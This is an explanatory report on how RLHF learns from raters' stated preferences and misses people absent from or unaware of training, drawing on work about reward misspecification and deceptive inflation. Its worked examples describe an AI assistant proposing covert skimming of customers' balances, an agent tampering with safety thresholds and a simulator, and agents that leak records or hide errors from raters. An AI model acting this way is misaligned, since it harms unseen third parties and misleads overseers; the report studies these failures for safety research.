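# Learning human values from stated preferences when the people affected are absent, scattered or unaware

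## What does it mean to learn values from stated preferences, and whom does it leave out?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's opinions of their output. Developers use it for behaviour that people can recognise but nobody can write down as a rule, such as a clear explanation or a tactful reply. A person compares two outputs and says which is better, a second model learns to predict such choices, and the developers then adjust the AI system to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls RLHF the dominant method of its kind for large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

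A verdict of this sort is a stated preference, meaning what a person says they prefer when asked, as opposed to what their choices reveal. The people who give the verdicts, whether users of the system or paid raters, are its feedback-givers. They are seldom the only people affected. An affected party is anyone whose life or interests an action changes, whether or not they gave feedback. When an assistant drafts a redundancy plan or a pricing policy, most affected parties will never be asked to compare its responses. Whether training on stated preferences can take account of them is partly a technical question about what the data contain and partly a philosophical one about what counts as harming or wronging somebody.

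### From a comparison to a trained model

The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, who worked with simulated robots and Atari games. They showed contractors two video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. A contractor could pick one, call them equal, or say they couldn't be compared, in which case the researchers left the pair out of the data. A typical answer took three to five seconds. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of such answers. It is unclear how anyone would write a rule by hand to score that movement.

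In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, and called the result InstructGPT. Nathan Lambert's textbook, The RLHF Book, still presents their three-step recipe as the canonical one.

1. About 40 contractors wrote model answers to prompts, some of which OpenAI's customers had submitted and some of which the contractors had made up. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.
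2. The contractors then ranked the system's own answers, between four and nine at a time, from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. On rankings for some 33,000 prompts the team trained a reward model, which is a model fitted to comparisons that gives each output a score.
3. The language model wrote answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. The team subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the model drifted far from where it had started, because a model that chases a learned score too hard begins to exploit the score's mistakes.

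Contractors supplied no labels for the third step, which was the last and most forceful stage of training. If the reward model did not learn something from the comparisons, the model being trained had no other way to learn it at that stage.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. The RLHF Book places it between instruction tuning, which is the imitation in step 1, and reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, which is called direct preference optimisation. Coyne points out that nearly everything about the raters' role also applies to this variant. Other developers have a language model make some of the comparisons. The leading companies have not made public how much they rely on human judgements and how much on machine ones.

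### What the score measures

To get from "A is better" to a number, both teams used a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of output A, and σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5. The gap is 1 and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the model predicts that A will win with probability 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points estimates the probability that one player will beat the other.

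Training reverses this calculation, using raters' choices to estimate the scores. For each pair, it computes a loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and it adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss. With the scores above, a rater who picks A produces a loss of 0.31, and a rater who picks B produces a loss of 1.31, which changes the scores more. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is log(73/27), again about 1. In practice, most InstructGPT comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, so training had to pool evidence across similar pairs.

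Only the difference between the two scores matters in this formula. Adding ten points to both leaves every prediction the same, so a score of zero does not mean "harmless" or anything else in particular. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is merely better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be bad. So if two answers would hurt the same stranger equally, the rater's choice between them carries no information about the stranger. The strength of the rater's preference also tends to be lost. Some early interfaces let raters mark on an eight-point scale how much better one answer was, but the developers reduced this to a plain win or loss before training. A single score also has to combine many different qualities, among which Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste.

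### Whose life is the preference about?

Economists have long had two ways of finding out what people want. The environmental economists Hanley and Czajkowski describe stated preference methods as using choices that people make in hypothetical settings controlled by an experimenter. Revealed preference methods use what people actually do. To value a wetland, an economist could ask households what they would pay to save it (stated preferences) or observe how far they travel to visit it (revealed preferences).

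*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) classes direct comparisons between options as stated preferences. Although a rater's click is a kind of behaviour and might be called a revealed preference, the rater is only choosing between two texts and does not have to live with the advice in either.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that revealed preferences are informative only about choices people face in real life, so they are a poor guide to emergencies. Stated preferences can be about anything, including a scheme that no firm has tried yet, but people give up nothing by stating them. Neither kind of evidence helps much when people do not know what is going on. For example, a customer who keeps her account open while the bank quietly overcharges her has not shown that she accepts the overcharging.

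The word "preference" also covers both what people want for themselves and what they think should happen to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "A prefers X to Y", which leaves open whose life X and Y concern. A passenger who says "I would rather have the aisle seat" is talking about her own life, and she is about as good an authority on that as one could find. If she says "The airline should not seat a small child away from his parents", she is making a judgment about other people, and she can be wrong because she lacks the facts or does not much care.

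A comparison screen records a rater's own preference and a judgment made under instructions as the same click. The InstructGPT contractors had to infer what each user wanted, put helpfulness to that user first, watch for false or toxic text, and follow the researchers' written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and themselves, and did not claim that these were the right people to ask. Coyne distinguishes three jobs that raters might be doing: extending the designers' own judgments to new cases, giving evidence about some fact (including what a community thinks), or deciding with some authority as representatives of the public. Instructions that ask whether an output is "harmless" usually fit all three, and raters may well differ over which job they think they are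 doing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly complain that developers confuse a judgment under one norm ("is this answer rude?") with an overall preference.

How well the data reflects the interests of people outside the process depends on which kind of preference raters report. If raters report only what they would like for themselves, a stranger's loss doesn't appear in the data unless it bothers a rater personally. If they report what they think ought to happen, the stranger counts only as much as the raters notice and care. Judgments about other people are therefore the main way outsiders' interests enter the data, but they can also harm outsiders. Gabriel, citing the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, warns that people also have preferences about how others conduct their private lives, and that some preferences are malicious. A system that counts all of these automatically could restrict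 the freedom of people who had no say.

### Four ways to be missing

An absent party is an affected party whom nobody ever asks, such as a stranger, an animal or a future person. If two flatmates agree to keep a drum kit in the back bedroom without consulting the family next door, the family is an absent party. They will soon find out and may complain, but they had no part in the decision.

In RLHF, the people left out are all those who aren't in the pool of raters giving feedback. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a model trained on pooled comparisons affects people's welfare, on average, exactly as if someone answered each query by drawing a rater at random and copying that rater's choice. The result holds in a simplified setting where each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features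 and the system meets the same mix of queries in use as in training. In that setting, whoever recruits the raters determines, deliberately or not, how much different people's preferences count, and people outside the pool are never drawn.

A diffuse harm is a loss spread over many people, each of whom loses very little. A driver blocks a lane while he collects a coffee, and two hundred people get to work thirty seconds late. Together they lose an hour and forty minutes. If you interviewed any one of them that evening, the delay would probably not come up.

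An unaware party is an affected party who does not know about the act or its effect on them. For example, a job applicant never learns that she got no interviews because a former employer wrote her a spiteful and false reference.

A non-objecting party knows of the act but raises no complaint. For example, a junior employee stays late every Friday because her manager asks her to, and says nothing. She may not mind, or she may fear for her job or have stopped expecting better. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on how people who have had little opportunity or hope can come to accept deprivation, so their preferences, stated or revealed, may understate what they are missing.

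A person can fit more than one of the four categories. The job applicant is both absent and unaware, and asking her opinion would achieve nothing until somebody told her about the letter. The unaware and non-objecting categories rarely overlap, because people can't choose not to complain about an act they have never heard of. The exception is a person who knows about the act but not its effect on them, such as a tenant who watches workmen sand down old paint without objecting, unaware that it contains lead.

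### One cent from a million accounts

The rest of this report uses one example. A payments firm asks an AI assistant for ways to raise revenue. The assistant proposes rounding customers' balances down, which takes one cent from each of a million accounts. The firm gains $10,000, and no customer notices.

The customers affected by the firm's rounding are absent, because nobody asks them, and unaware that it happens. Their loss is spread very thinly among them. They can't be counted as not objecting, because they don't know there is anything to object to. They could be if the firm announced the rounding in a notice and they read it and did not object, although the sums would be the same.

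On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it. Each customer would have had one more cent, but whether losing a cent that nobody misses makes anyone's life worse depends on one's theory of welfare, particularly on whether something can be bad for a person without affecting their experience.

Whether the firm wrongs its customers is a different question. To wrong a person is to violate what one owes them, whether or not it leaves them worse off. A baker who opens a better shop across the road can leave his rival much worse off without wronging her. Had the payments firm invested each customer's cent and returned two, every customer would have gained, but many would still say the firm had no right to touch the money. Gabriel gives similar examples: stealing may be in my interest though I am not entitled to steal,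 and punishing an innocent scapegoat may be in a society's collective interest and still be wrong. He describes rights as claims that individuals hold against collectives and that resist aggregation. If each customer has such a claim on her balance, neither the smallness of the cent nor the size of the $10,000 settles whether the firm wrongs her.

The customers will state no preference about the rounding, so a learner that uses stated preferences would have to find out about the harm from someone else. A rater who reads the proposal may think it is theft and mark it down, which would give the reward model a useful signal from someone who lost nothing. This depends on the rater seeing the harm, and Coyne, drawing on standpoint epistemology (the view that people's social position affects what they are able to know), notes that often only those in the relevant situation can anticipate how a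 decision will hurt them. It also depends on the rater's instructions. The InstructGPT team at first had contractors say whether an output was "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. In the final evaluations the contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but in the comparisons used for training they gave priority to helpfulness to the user. Here the user is the firm, and the rounding scheme is a good answer to its request.

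## Does a reward model count people who gave no feedback?

The interests of people who gave no feedback affect a reward model only through the raters' choices. Suppose the payments firm took a dollar from each account instead of a cent, and the raters, who had not thought about the customers, made the same choices. The customers would lose a hundred times as much, but the reward model would be the same. An outsider's loss can change the reward only if a rater knows about it, cares about it and chooses differently as a result.

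*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that a system trained on pooled answers from an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit aggregation rule and does not optimise society's preferences. An aggregation rule is a procedure for turning many people's preferences into one decision, as an election does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that developers who pool comparisons are in effect using the Borda count, even if they never chose a voting rule. In the Borda count, an option earns a point for every alternative that a voter ranks below it.

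### The one-cent scheme in numbers

Suppose the scheme is worth +1 to the firm and −0.001 to each of the million customers, while leaving the balances alone is worth 0 to everybody. The customers together lose 1,000, so the total is −999, and anyone who adds up gains and losses should reject the scheme. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that the firm, or any one customer, would prefer the scheme to leaving the balances alone.

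| Who compares the options | Value of the scheme to that person | Probability of preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| A rater who thinks only of the firm | +1 | 0.73 |
| A bystander who thinks only of himself | 0 | 0.50 |
| A customer who thinks only of herself | −0.001 | 0.49975 |
| A rater who adds up everyone's gains and losses | −999 | effectively 0 |

The customer is losing money, but her answers are almost indistinguishable from coin tosses. With n comparisons, the standard error of a share near one half is 0.5/√n, so her gap of 0.00025 equals two standard errors only when n is 16 million. If each of the million customers answered once, the expected gap would be only half a standard error, and the observed share could easily fall on the wrong side of one half. If the pool also included firm-minded raters, one in about 925 would be enough to push the expected share above one half.

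Adding the firm's gain to the customers' losses assumes that different people's utilities lie on a common scale, and that the firm's +1 stands for gains to actual people, such as its owners. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that any such comparison needs a moral justification that utility theory alone can't supply, though they accept that some cases are clear, such as one person's severe illness outweighing another's dislike of wearing a mask. Choice data can't settle the matter either, because the Bradley–Terry formula estimates how much a person has at stake from how consistently she chooses, so it can't distinguish a decisive person from one with a lot to lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater could get a model that suits her better by answering as if her preferences were stronger than they are.

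The figure of 16 million also depends on the assumption that people choose more erratically when less is at stake. If customers always picked the option that was better for them, by however little, a pool containing all of them would reject the scheme almost unanimously. A real customer, told that the firm wanted to skim her account, would probably say no. She would be expressing a view about what the firm may do with her money, so her answer would be little evidence of what a cent is worth to her. The calculation applies to comparisons that reflect only the size of each person's own loss.

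Most raters will be neither the firm nor its customers. Suppose a rater believes that the scheme affects n customers, and gives each customer's interests c times the weight she gives the firm's. She then values the scheme at

1 − 0.001 × c × n

and turns against it when c × n exceeds 1,000. A rater who cares about each customer as much as about the firm (c = 1) but pictures a few hundred of them will still favour the scheme. One who pictures the full million needs to give each of them only slightly more than a thousandth of the firm's weight. Because the two factors multiply, no amount of concern helps if the rater doesn't realise that anyone loses money, and no amount of knowledge helps if she doesn't care.

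### When is leaving someone out a mistake?

A developer could answer that it never set out to count the customers. Coyne distinguishes three jobs that raters can do, and whether this is a good defence depends on which one they were doing.

On the extension model, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Designers may overrule a rater whenever they disagree, and they should choose raters who think as they do. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose researchers screened applicants partly by how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own. On this model, Coyne considers complaints about an unrepresentative pool misplaced. If the raters let through rounding that the designers would have condemned, their mistake was failing to copy the designers, and the customers have no complaint of their own. The one exception is when the designers themselves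 want to follow an outside standard, such as whether an output really harms anyone. They should then choose raters who are good at detecting harm.

On the evidence model, a rater's verdict gives the designers a reason to change their minds. Who should be in the pool of raters depends on what the evidence is about. If it is about the community's views, the pool should mirror the community, and Coyne holds that an unrepresentative pool wrongs the groups it leaves out, much as their absence from politics or art would. If it is about a fact, such as whether the rounding costs customers money, matching the community's proportions matters less than including people whose experience lets them notice different kinds of harm. One former bank auditor might then be more useful than a thousand raters drawn at random.

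On the authority model, the raters are a kind of "mini-legislature". Like a vote, their decision gives the developer a reason to act whether or not it is correct. Since nobody elected them, their authority rests on their being a random and representative sample of the public, and on the developer's consent to be bound. Leaving people out therefore directly undermines that authority, but including them may still achieve little. If the firm drew a perfectly representative sample of the people its scheme affects, and each voted her own interest with the probabilities above, the result would be close to a tie.

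Coyne recommends choosing the model according to the question. The extension model will usually do for matters of style, since the product belongs to the developer. Raters should serve as evidence when a standard holds regardless of what anyone thinks. The evidence model doesn't fit questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the issue. Whether customers lose a cent is a factual question, so it is an error to exclude everyone who might notice the loss. Whether the firm may take a cent that nobody will miss could be a contested question, and a developer might want a representative panel to judge it. Coyne suggests collecting these judgments separately instead of asking for one overall verdict. He also warns against mislabelling raters. If a company describes its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public but screens them for agreement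 with its own staff, it appears to pass on responsibility that it has kept.

### Counting welfare explicitly

Developers could instead try to calculate what a trained model does to each person's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues set out a way to do this in August 2026. They describe every answer by a fixed list of features. For a query with two possible answers, α is the list of differences between them. Each person n has a list of weights, θₙ, for how much she values each feature, and her gain from one answer over the other is the inner product α·θₙ, which means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up the results. The trained model has weights of its own, θ, and gives the first answer with probability σ(α·θ). They define its impact vector as

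ψ = the average, over queries, of α × (σ(α·θ) − ½)

The vector ψ lists how much of each feature the model delivers, compared with a model that answers by tossing a coin. Person n's welfare is θₙ·ψ. The vector is the same for everyone, but their welfare differs because they value its entries differently.

The payments firm example can be worked through with a single query and two features, revenue for the firm and money taken from customers. Adopting the scheme raises each by one unit, so α = (1, 1). The firm's weights are (1, 0) and a customer's are (0, −0.001). If all the raters think only of the firm, the trained model adopts the scheme with probability 0.731 and ψ = (0.231, 0.231). Compared with a coin toss, the firm gains 0.231 and each customer loses 0.000231, for a total loss of 231 across the million customers. A model that always refused would have ψ = (−0.5, −0.5), so the firm would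 lose 0.5 and the customers would gain 500 in total.

The customers' losses appear in this calculation because the example stipulates their weights. In practice somebody has to estimate them, and Wojtowicz and colleagues do so by fitting each participant's weights to that participant's own choices. A planner who wants to maximise welfare then adds up wₙ × (θₙ·ψ) over the participants, where wₙ is the importance given to person n. We can infer from the formulas that a person whose preferences nobody has estimated contributes no term to the sum, because she has no θₙ.

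In one dataset that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, respondents chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, given five features such as the life years each would gain and the years each had waited. The researchers' method calculates the welfare of the respondents, who count as doing well when the system allocates kidneys as they think best. The patients, whose lives depend on the decision, appear only as features that respondents value to different degrees. The same is true of the pedestrians and passengers in a second dataset, in which respondents decided whom a vehicle should spare in imaginary trolley problems.

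The framework makes it possible to measure how one rater's participation affects other people. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this effect an alignment externality, after the economists' term for a transaction's effect on people outside it. It is a person's welfare under the model trained with a given rater's answers, minus her welfare under the model trained without them. If a developer adds one firm-minded rater to a pool of one indifferent bystander, the chance that the model adopts the scheme rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. The new rater's externality is about −0.00012 for each customer, or −116 for all of them combined. Ordinary RLHF doesn't remove such effects. Giving an answer slightly more weight can change total welfare, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that training guarantees only that these changes average to zero across answers. For the best possible weighting, each change would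 have to be zero.

They also show that a planner can limit harm by maximising total welfare while keeping each person's welfare, θₙ·ψ, above a floor, bₙ. This is mathematically equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below their floors. They tested the idea on a dataset of 2,387 annotators' preferences between chatbot responses. Ordinary RLHF and maximising total welfare each left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have, even though these people had given feedback. Floors prevented this but reduced average welfare, and higher floors reduced it more.

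When a harm is diffuse, the effect of a floor depends heavily on how the planner sets it. A model that always adopts the rounding scheme costs each customer 0.0005 relative to a coin toss. A floor that allows each person to lose up to 0.001 therefore has no effect, even though the customers together lose 500. If the floor instead limits each person's loss to a tenth of what she could possibly gain, the model may adopt the scheme at most 55% of the time. A floor under the customers' combined welfare would also work, and a rule that nobody may end up worse off than under the status quo excludes the scheme entirely. But all of these protect only people whose preferences are in the calculation. If the calculation includes the firm but not the customers, the planner adopts the scheme every time.

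### What an optimiser does to things its objective omits

The missing term for people who gave no feedback would matter less if the system did not affect them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a theorem with conditions under which it will. The paper considers an agent working for a human, called the principal. The theory is general rather than specific to language models, and it predates InstructGPT.

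In the model, the principal wants more of each of L attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all keep rising. The agent receives a fixed objective that covers only J of these attributes, where J is less than L, and optimises it as far as it can.

- For any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
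- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, optimising the objective eventually lowers the principal's utility to or below any given level. The theorem also shows that this outcome is not guaranteed without compactness.

For example, let r be the firm's revenue and c its customers' interests, both starting at 0. Let the principal's utility be r + c, and let the limit on resources be eʳ + eᶜ ≤ 2. An agent that maximises r alone can never raise it above 0.69, but it can always get a little closer by lowering c further. Lowering c to −1 raises r to 0.49, for a total of −0.51. Lowering c to −5 raises r to almost 0.69, for a total of about −4.3. The agent keeps going because its objective doesn't include c. If c could never fall below −1, the damage would stop there, which is why the theorem needs the condition about low values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give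 the example of a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Whichever two of these the designers put in the objective, optimising it eventually leaves them worse off than when they started.

The theorem is about things the principal values. If the firm does not care about its customers, their balances are not among the L attributes, and the theorem predicts no loss to the firm. The theorem also applies to outsiders if the utility function represents everyone's welfare, with no change to the mathematics. It then implies that other people will suffer, though the designer may never have a reason to regret it.

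It also assumes that the objective gives the omitted attribute no weight, but raters who care a little about customers will produce a reward model that gives c a little weight. In the example above, if c gets a tenth of its proper weight, the agent stops lowering c at about −1.7, for a total of −1.1. If c gets a thousandth, the agent stops at about −6.2, for a total of −5.5. Even slight concern for customers therefore limits the loss, which would otherwise be unlimited, but the loss may still be large.

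Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe three remedies. The first is for the agent to hold every unmentioned attribute at its present level, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. They concede that this is hard when the unmentioned attributes are numerous and unknown. The second is for the principal to keep revising the objective, each time adding the attributes that currently matter most to her. This guarantees improvement for a while, provided the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. The third is to combine the two methods, which leads to the best achievable state. Revising the objective helps the customers only if the person revising it can see what is happening to their accounts.

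*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) studies objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about, explicitly including rewards learned through RLHF. It proves that for a highly capable agent to perform acceptably, a fixed objective of this kind must carry at least D/p bits of information about what the designer wants. Each possible outcome has an average chance, across the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these averages. D is a statistical distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the minimum acceptable performance and roughly what the agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. The designer has to identify a safe outcome and a long list of alternatives in case it proves unattainable.

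If acceptable performance is 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so collecting that many bits would take at least 2.3 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the objective for a realistic coding agent would need millions or billions of terabytes.

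This extends the earlier theorem to objectives that leave out no identifiable attribute. Such an objective can still be dangerous if it contains too little information for the amount of optimisation applied to it. In one of the paper's examples, an electricity company rewards an agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator, which puts everyone on the grid at risk of a blackout.

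The result rests on strong assumptions: the objective never changes, the agent understands its environment and optimises fully, and what the designer values is unrelated to what is attainable. The basic version also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting outcomes in the same cluster share a value, but real reward models generalise in more complicated ways. They also prove that weaker optimisation can be useful. However little information an objective is allowed to carry, some objective within that limit, optimised at some level of pressure, improves on having no AI system, provided that some of the best uninformed ways of acting would turn out better than others. Penalties that keep a language model close to its starting point, like the one in InstructGPT, limit optimisation. They also propose continuing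 to learn people's preferences while the system is in use. In their model too, the preferences are the designer's, and an outsider's loss matters only if the designer minds it.

### Can raters simply be impartial?

The mathematics allows a rater to give the customers full weight. The rater in the last row of the table does so, and she rejects the scheme every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think raters already do something like this, since developers usually ask them whether an answer meets a standard such as harmlessness. On this view, if a reward model gives the customers no weight, the cause is particular raters or instructions, and better ones would fix the problem.

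The reply is good as far as concern for others goes, because raters need very little of it. In *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023), a public-spirited voter gives a weight of γ to everyone's total welfare and 1 − γ to her own. The paper uses this model because self-interested voters can elect an option with a small fraction of the best option's total welfare, a hundredth in one example. A rater who identifies with the payments firm but has some public spirit values the scheme at (1 − γ) × 1 + γ × (−999), or 1 − 1,000γ, so she opposes it once γ exceeds 0.001. If γ is 0.01, she prefers the scheme only about once in 8,000 comparisons.

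This assumes that she thinks about the total. If she instead considers how bad the scheme is for the typical person it affects, the average loss is about 0.001, and she will still favour the scheme unless γ is above 0.999. To reject the scheme, an impartial rater who wishes the customers well therefore also has to multiply a loss too small to notice by a million, and how many people do that is an empirical question. She also has to know that there is a loss, which is unlikely if the assistant describes its plan as "standardising balance precision".

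She also needs to know which question she is answering. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users, when asked, say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories. This answer accurately reports what they would enjoy, but it doesn't show that they think such a model is acceptable once they consider the writers. Instructions that put the user first, like InstructGPT's, encourage a similar answer about the rounding scheme.

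Hiring more raters will cancel out individual mistakes but not a blind spot that most of them share. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, systems trained on their answers will almost certainly cause harm. Impartial raters can also disagree on principle. If the firm stood to gain 2,000 instead of 1, a rater who adds up gains and losses would approve of the scheme, while one who thinks customers have a right to their balances would still reject it. The reward model would learn a mixture of their views, weighted by how many raters of each kind the developer happened to hire.

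Even an ideal panel can judge only the cases that developers show it. Suppose it approves a rounding rule for business accounts, where a cent is trivial, and the firm later extends the rule to customers who live on a few dollars a day. Their loss is more serious than any the panel considered, but the reward stays the same until somebody asks the panel again.

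## What happens when the people giving feedback cannot see the harm?

A rater who cares deeply about strangers will still reward an AI system for hurting them if she cannot see the harm. This matters more now that assistants run programs, search the web and edit files before they report back, because raters do not see most of that work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF teaches a system when raters judge it on partial information.

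### How good a result looks

In their model, the state is everything that is true of the world the agent acts in, including files it has copied and errors it has run into. The agent sees the full state, but the rater sees only part of it, called the observation, such as a log or a finished report. Her belief is the probability she gives to each course of events that could have produced what she saw.

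Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s, by the rater's own standards, and let B(s | o) be the probability she gives to s after seeing o. She values what she sees at

Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

which is the average value of everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely she thinks it is. She then compares two outputs by the Bradley–Terry formula, using these averages in place of the true values. Ordinary RLHF makes no allowance for this and treats her choice as a verdict on what the agent actually did. With enough comparisons, the reward model therefore learns how good each course of events looks to her. Lang and colleagues write J for the average true value that an agent achieves and J_obs for the average value it appears to achieve. Training maximises J_obs.

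Suppose the payments firm asks an agent for a report on late payments. Plan A uses only the firm's own totals and produces a report of quality 7. Plan B produces a report of quality 8, but the agent copies a stranger's financial records to an unprotected server, which does the stranger a harm of 10. The true value of Plan A is therefore 7, and that of Plan B is −2. The rater sees only the reports. If she thinks a report like B's involves a leak with probability q, she values it at 8 − 10q, so she values B above A whenever q is below 0.1. At q = 0.05, she values B at 7.5 and picks it over A about 62% of the time. An agent that fully maximises the learned score chooses Plan B every time.

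Making raters more suspicious would not solve this. Suppose the agent could also follow a plan C, in which it does the same work as in B but keeps the records safe, and the result is slightly worse. The rater can't tell from the report alone whether the agent followed B or C, so she suspects both equally.

| Plan | True value | Apparent value if q = 0.05 | Apparent value if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
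| A: uses no personal records | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B: better report, leaks the records | −2 | 7.5 | 5 |
| C: nearly as good a report, keeps the records safe | 7.9 | 7.4 | 4.9 |

Plan C is the best, but raters won't choose it however suspicious they are in general. General suspicion lowers their ratings of B and C by the same amount, so a trusting rater chooses B and a wary one chooses A.

It also doesn't help much if the rater's suspicion is accurate at first. Suppose 5% of such reports involved leaks when the raters started. Training on their answers favours B over C by a tenth of a point, so the share of reports involving leaks rises towards 100% while the raters still assume 5%. Lang and colleagues note that appearance would match the truth if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but they call this case unrealistic.

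### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two ways that learning from such feedback can go wrong, both based on the rater's errors. Her overestimation error is how much better a course of events looks to her than it is, and her underestimation error is how much worse it looks. Each is zero when she errs in the other direction.

Compared with a reference agent, an agent exhibits *deceptive inflation* if it raises both the rater's average overestimation error and J_obs. It exhibits *overjustification* if it lowers her average underestimation error but also lowers J, the true value.

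Choosing B over A at q = 0.05 is deceptive inflation. The rater overestimates B by 9.5 but does not overestimate A, and B looks better. Choosing A over C at q = 0.3 is overjustification. The rater judges A correctly and would have underestimated C by 3, but the firm gets a worse report because the agent avoided work that would have aroused suspicion. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked and leaves no time to plan next steps.

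Their theorem compares an agent that is optimal by J_obs but not by J with one that is optimal by J but not by J_obs. If the same state always produces the same observation and developers apply RLHF in the ordinary way, the first agent, which looks best to the people giving feedback, must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

For any agent, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The agent that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the agent that is best, so its gap is larger. A larger gap requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation, together with the higher J_obs, is called deceptive inflation, while less underestimation, together with the lower J, is called overjustification.

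This argument holds even if the agent does not intend to deceive anyone, and it also covers direct preference optimisation. The theorem does not establish how bad the result will be, and it does not apply when the truly best plan also looks best. If C's report were exactly as good as B's, the two would get the same score, so training would neither favour nor discourage the leak.

To check the theory, Lang and colleagues simulated an agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. When the rater was too trusting of logs without error messages, the agent learned to hide the errors. In a second task, the rater too readily took silence to mean that the agent had skipped the work, and the agent learned to print long logs that the rater would rather not have read. They had predicted how suspicious the rater must be for the agent's behaviour to change, and the simulations matched their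 predictions exactly in the first task and in all but four settings of the second.

### Correcting for what the rater believed

If developers knew what a rater believed, they could apply her feedback to the events she thought she saw. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand. Some approved because the hand seemed to be grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learning algorithm that accounted for this mistake would infer that people like grasping and would start to reward real grasps.

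This works only if the feedback contains enough information. Return to the leaked records, and suppose the developer knows that q is exactly 0.05. Let u be the value of the better report when the records stay safe and v its value when they leak. Comparisons with plan A, whose value of 7 serves as the fixed point, reveal that

0.95u + 0.05v = 7.5

The true values, u = 8 and v = −2, satisfy this equation, but so do u = 7.5 and v = 7.5, which would mean the leak doesn't matter, and u = 7.3 and v = 11.3, which would mean leaking is good. No number of further comparisons of the same kind would distinguish between them. Lang and colleagues call what the feedback leaves undetermined the *ambiguity*. They prove that two value functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited feedback if their difference, apart from a constant, averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation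 she could make.

Raters can resolve the ambiguity here by also comparing plan A with a report whose log openly shows a leak. That comparison gives v = −2, and the equation then gives u = 8. The log can be invented, since a rater can still say what she thinks of it. Because the agent sees the full state, a reward function with the right value for leaks can penalise leaks that no rater would have caught, which is encouraging for people who can't speak for themselves.

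The experimental evidence for the correction is thin. Lang and colleagues tested it in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF missed the best policy. It found the best policy in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values if there is no ambiguity.

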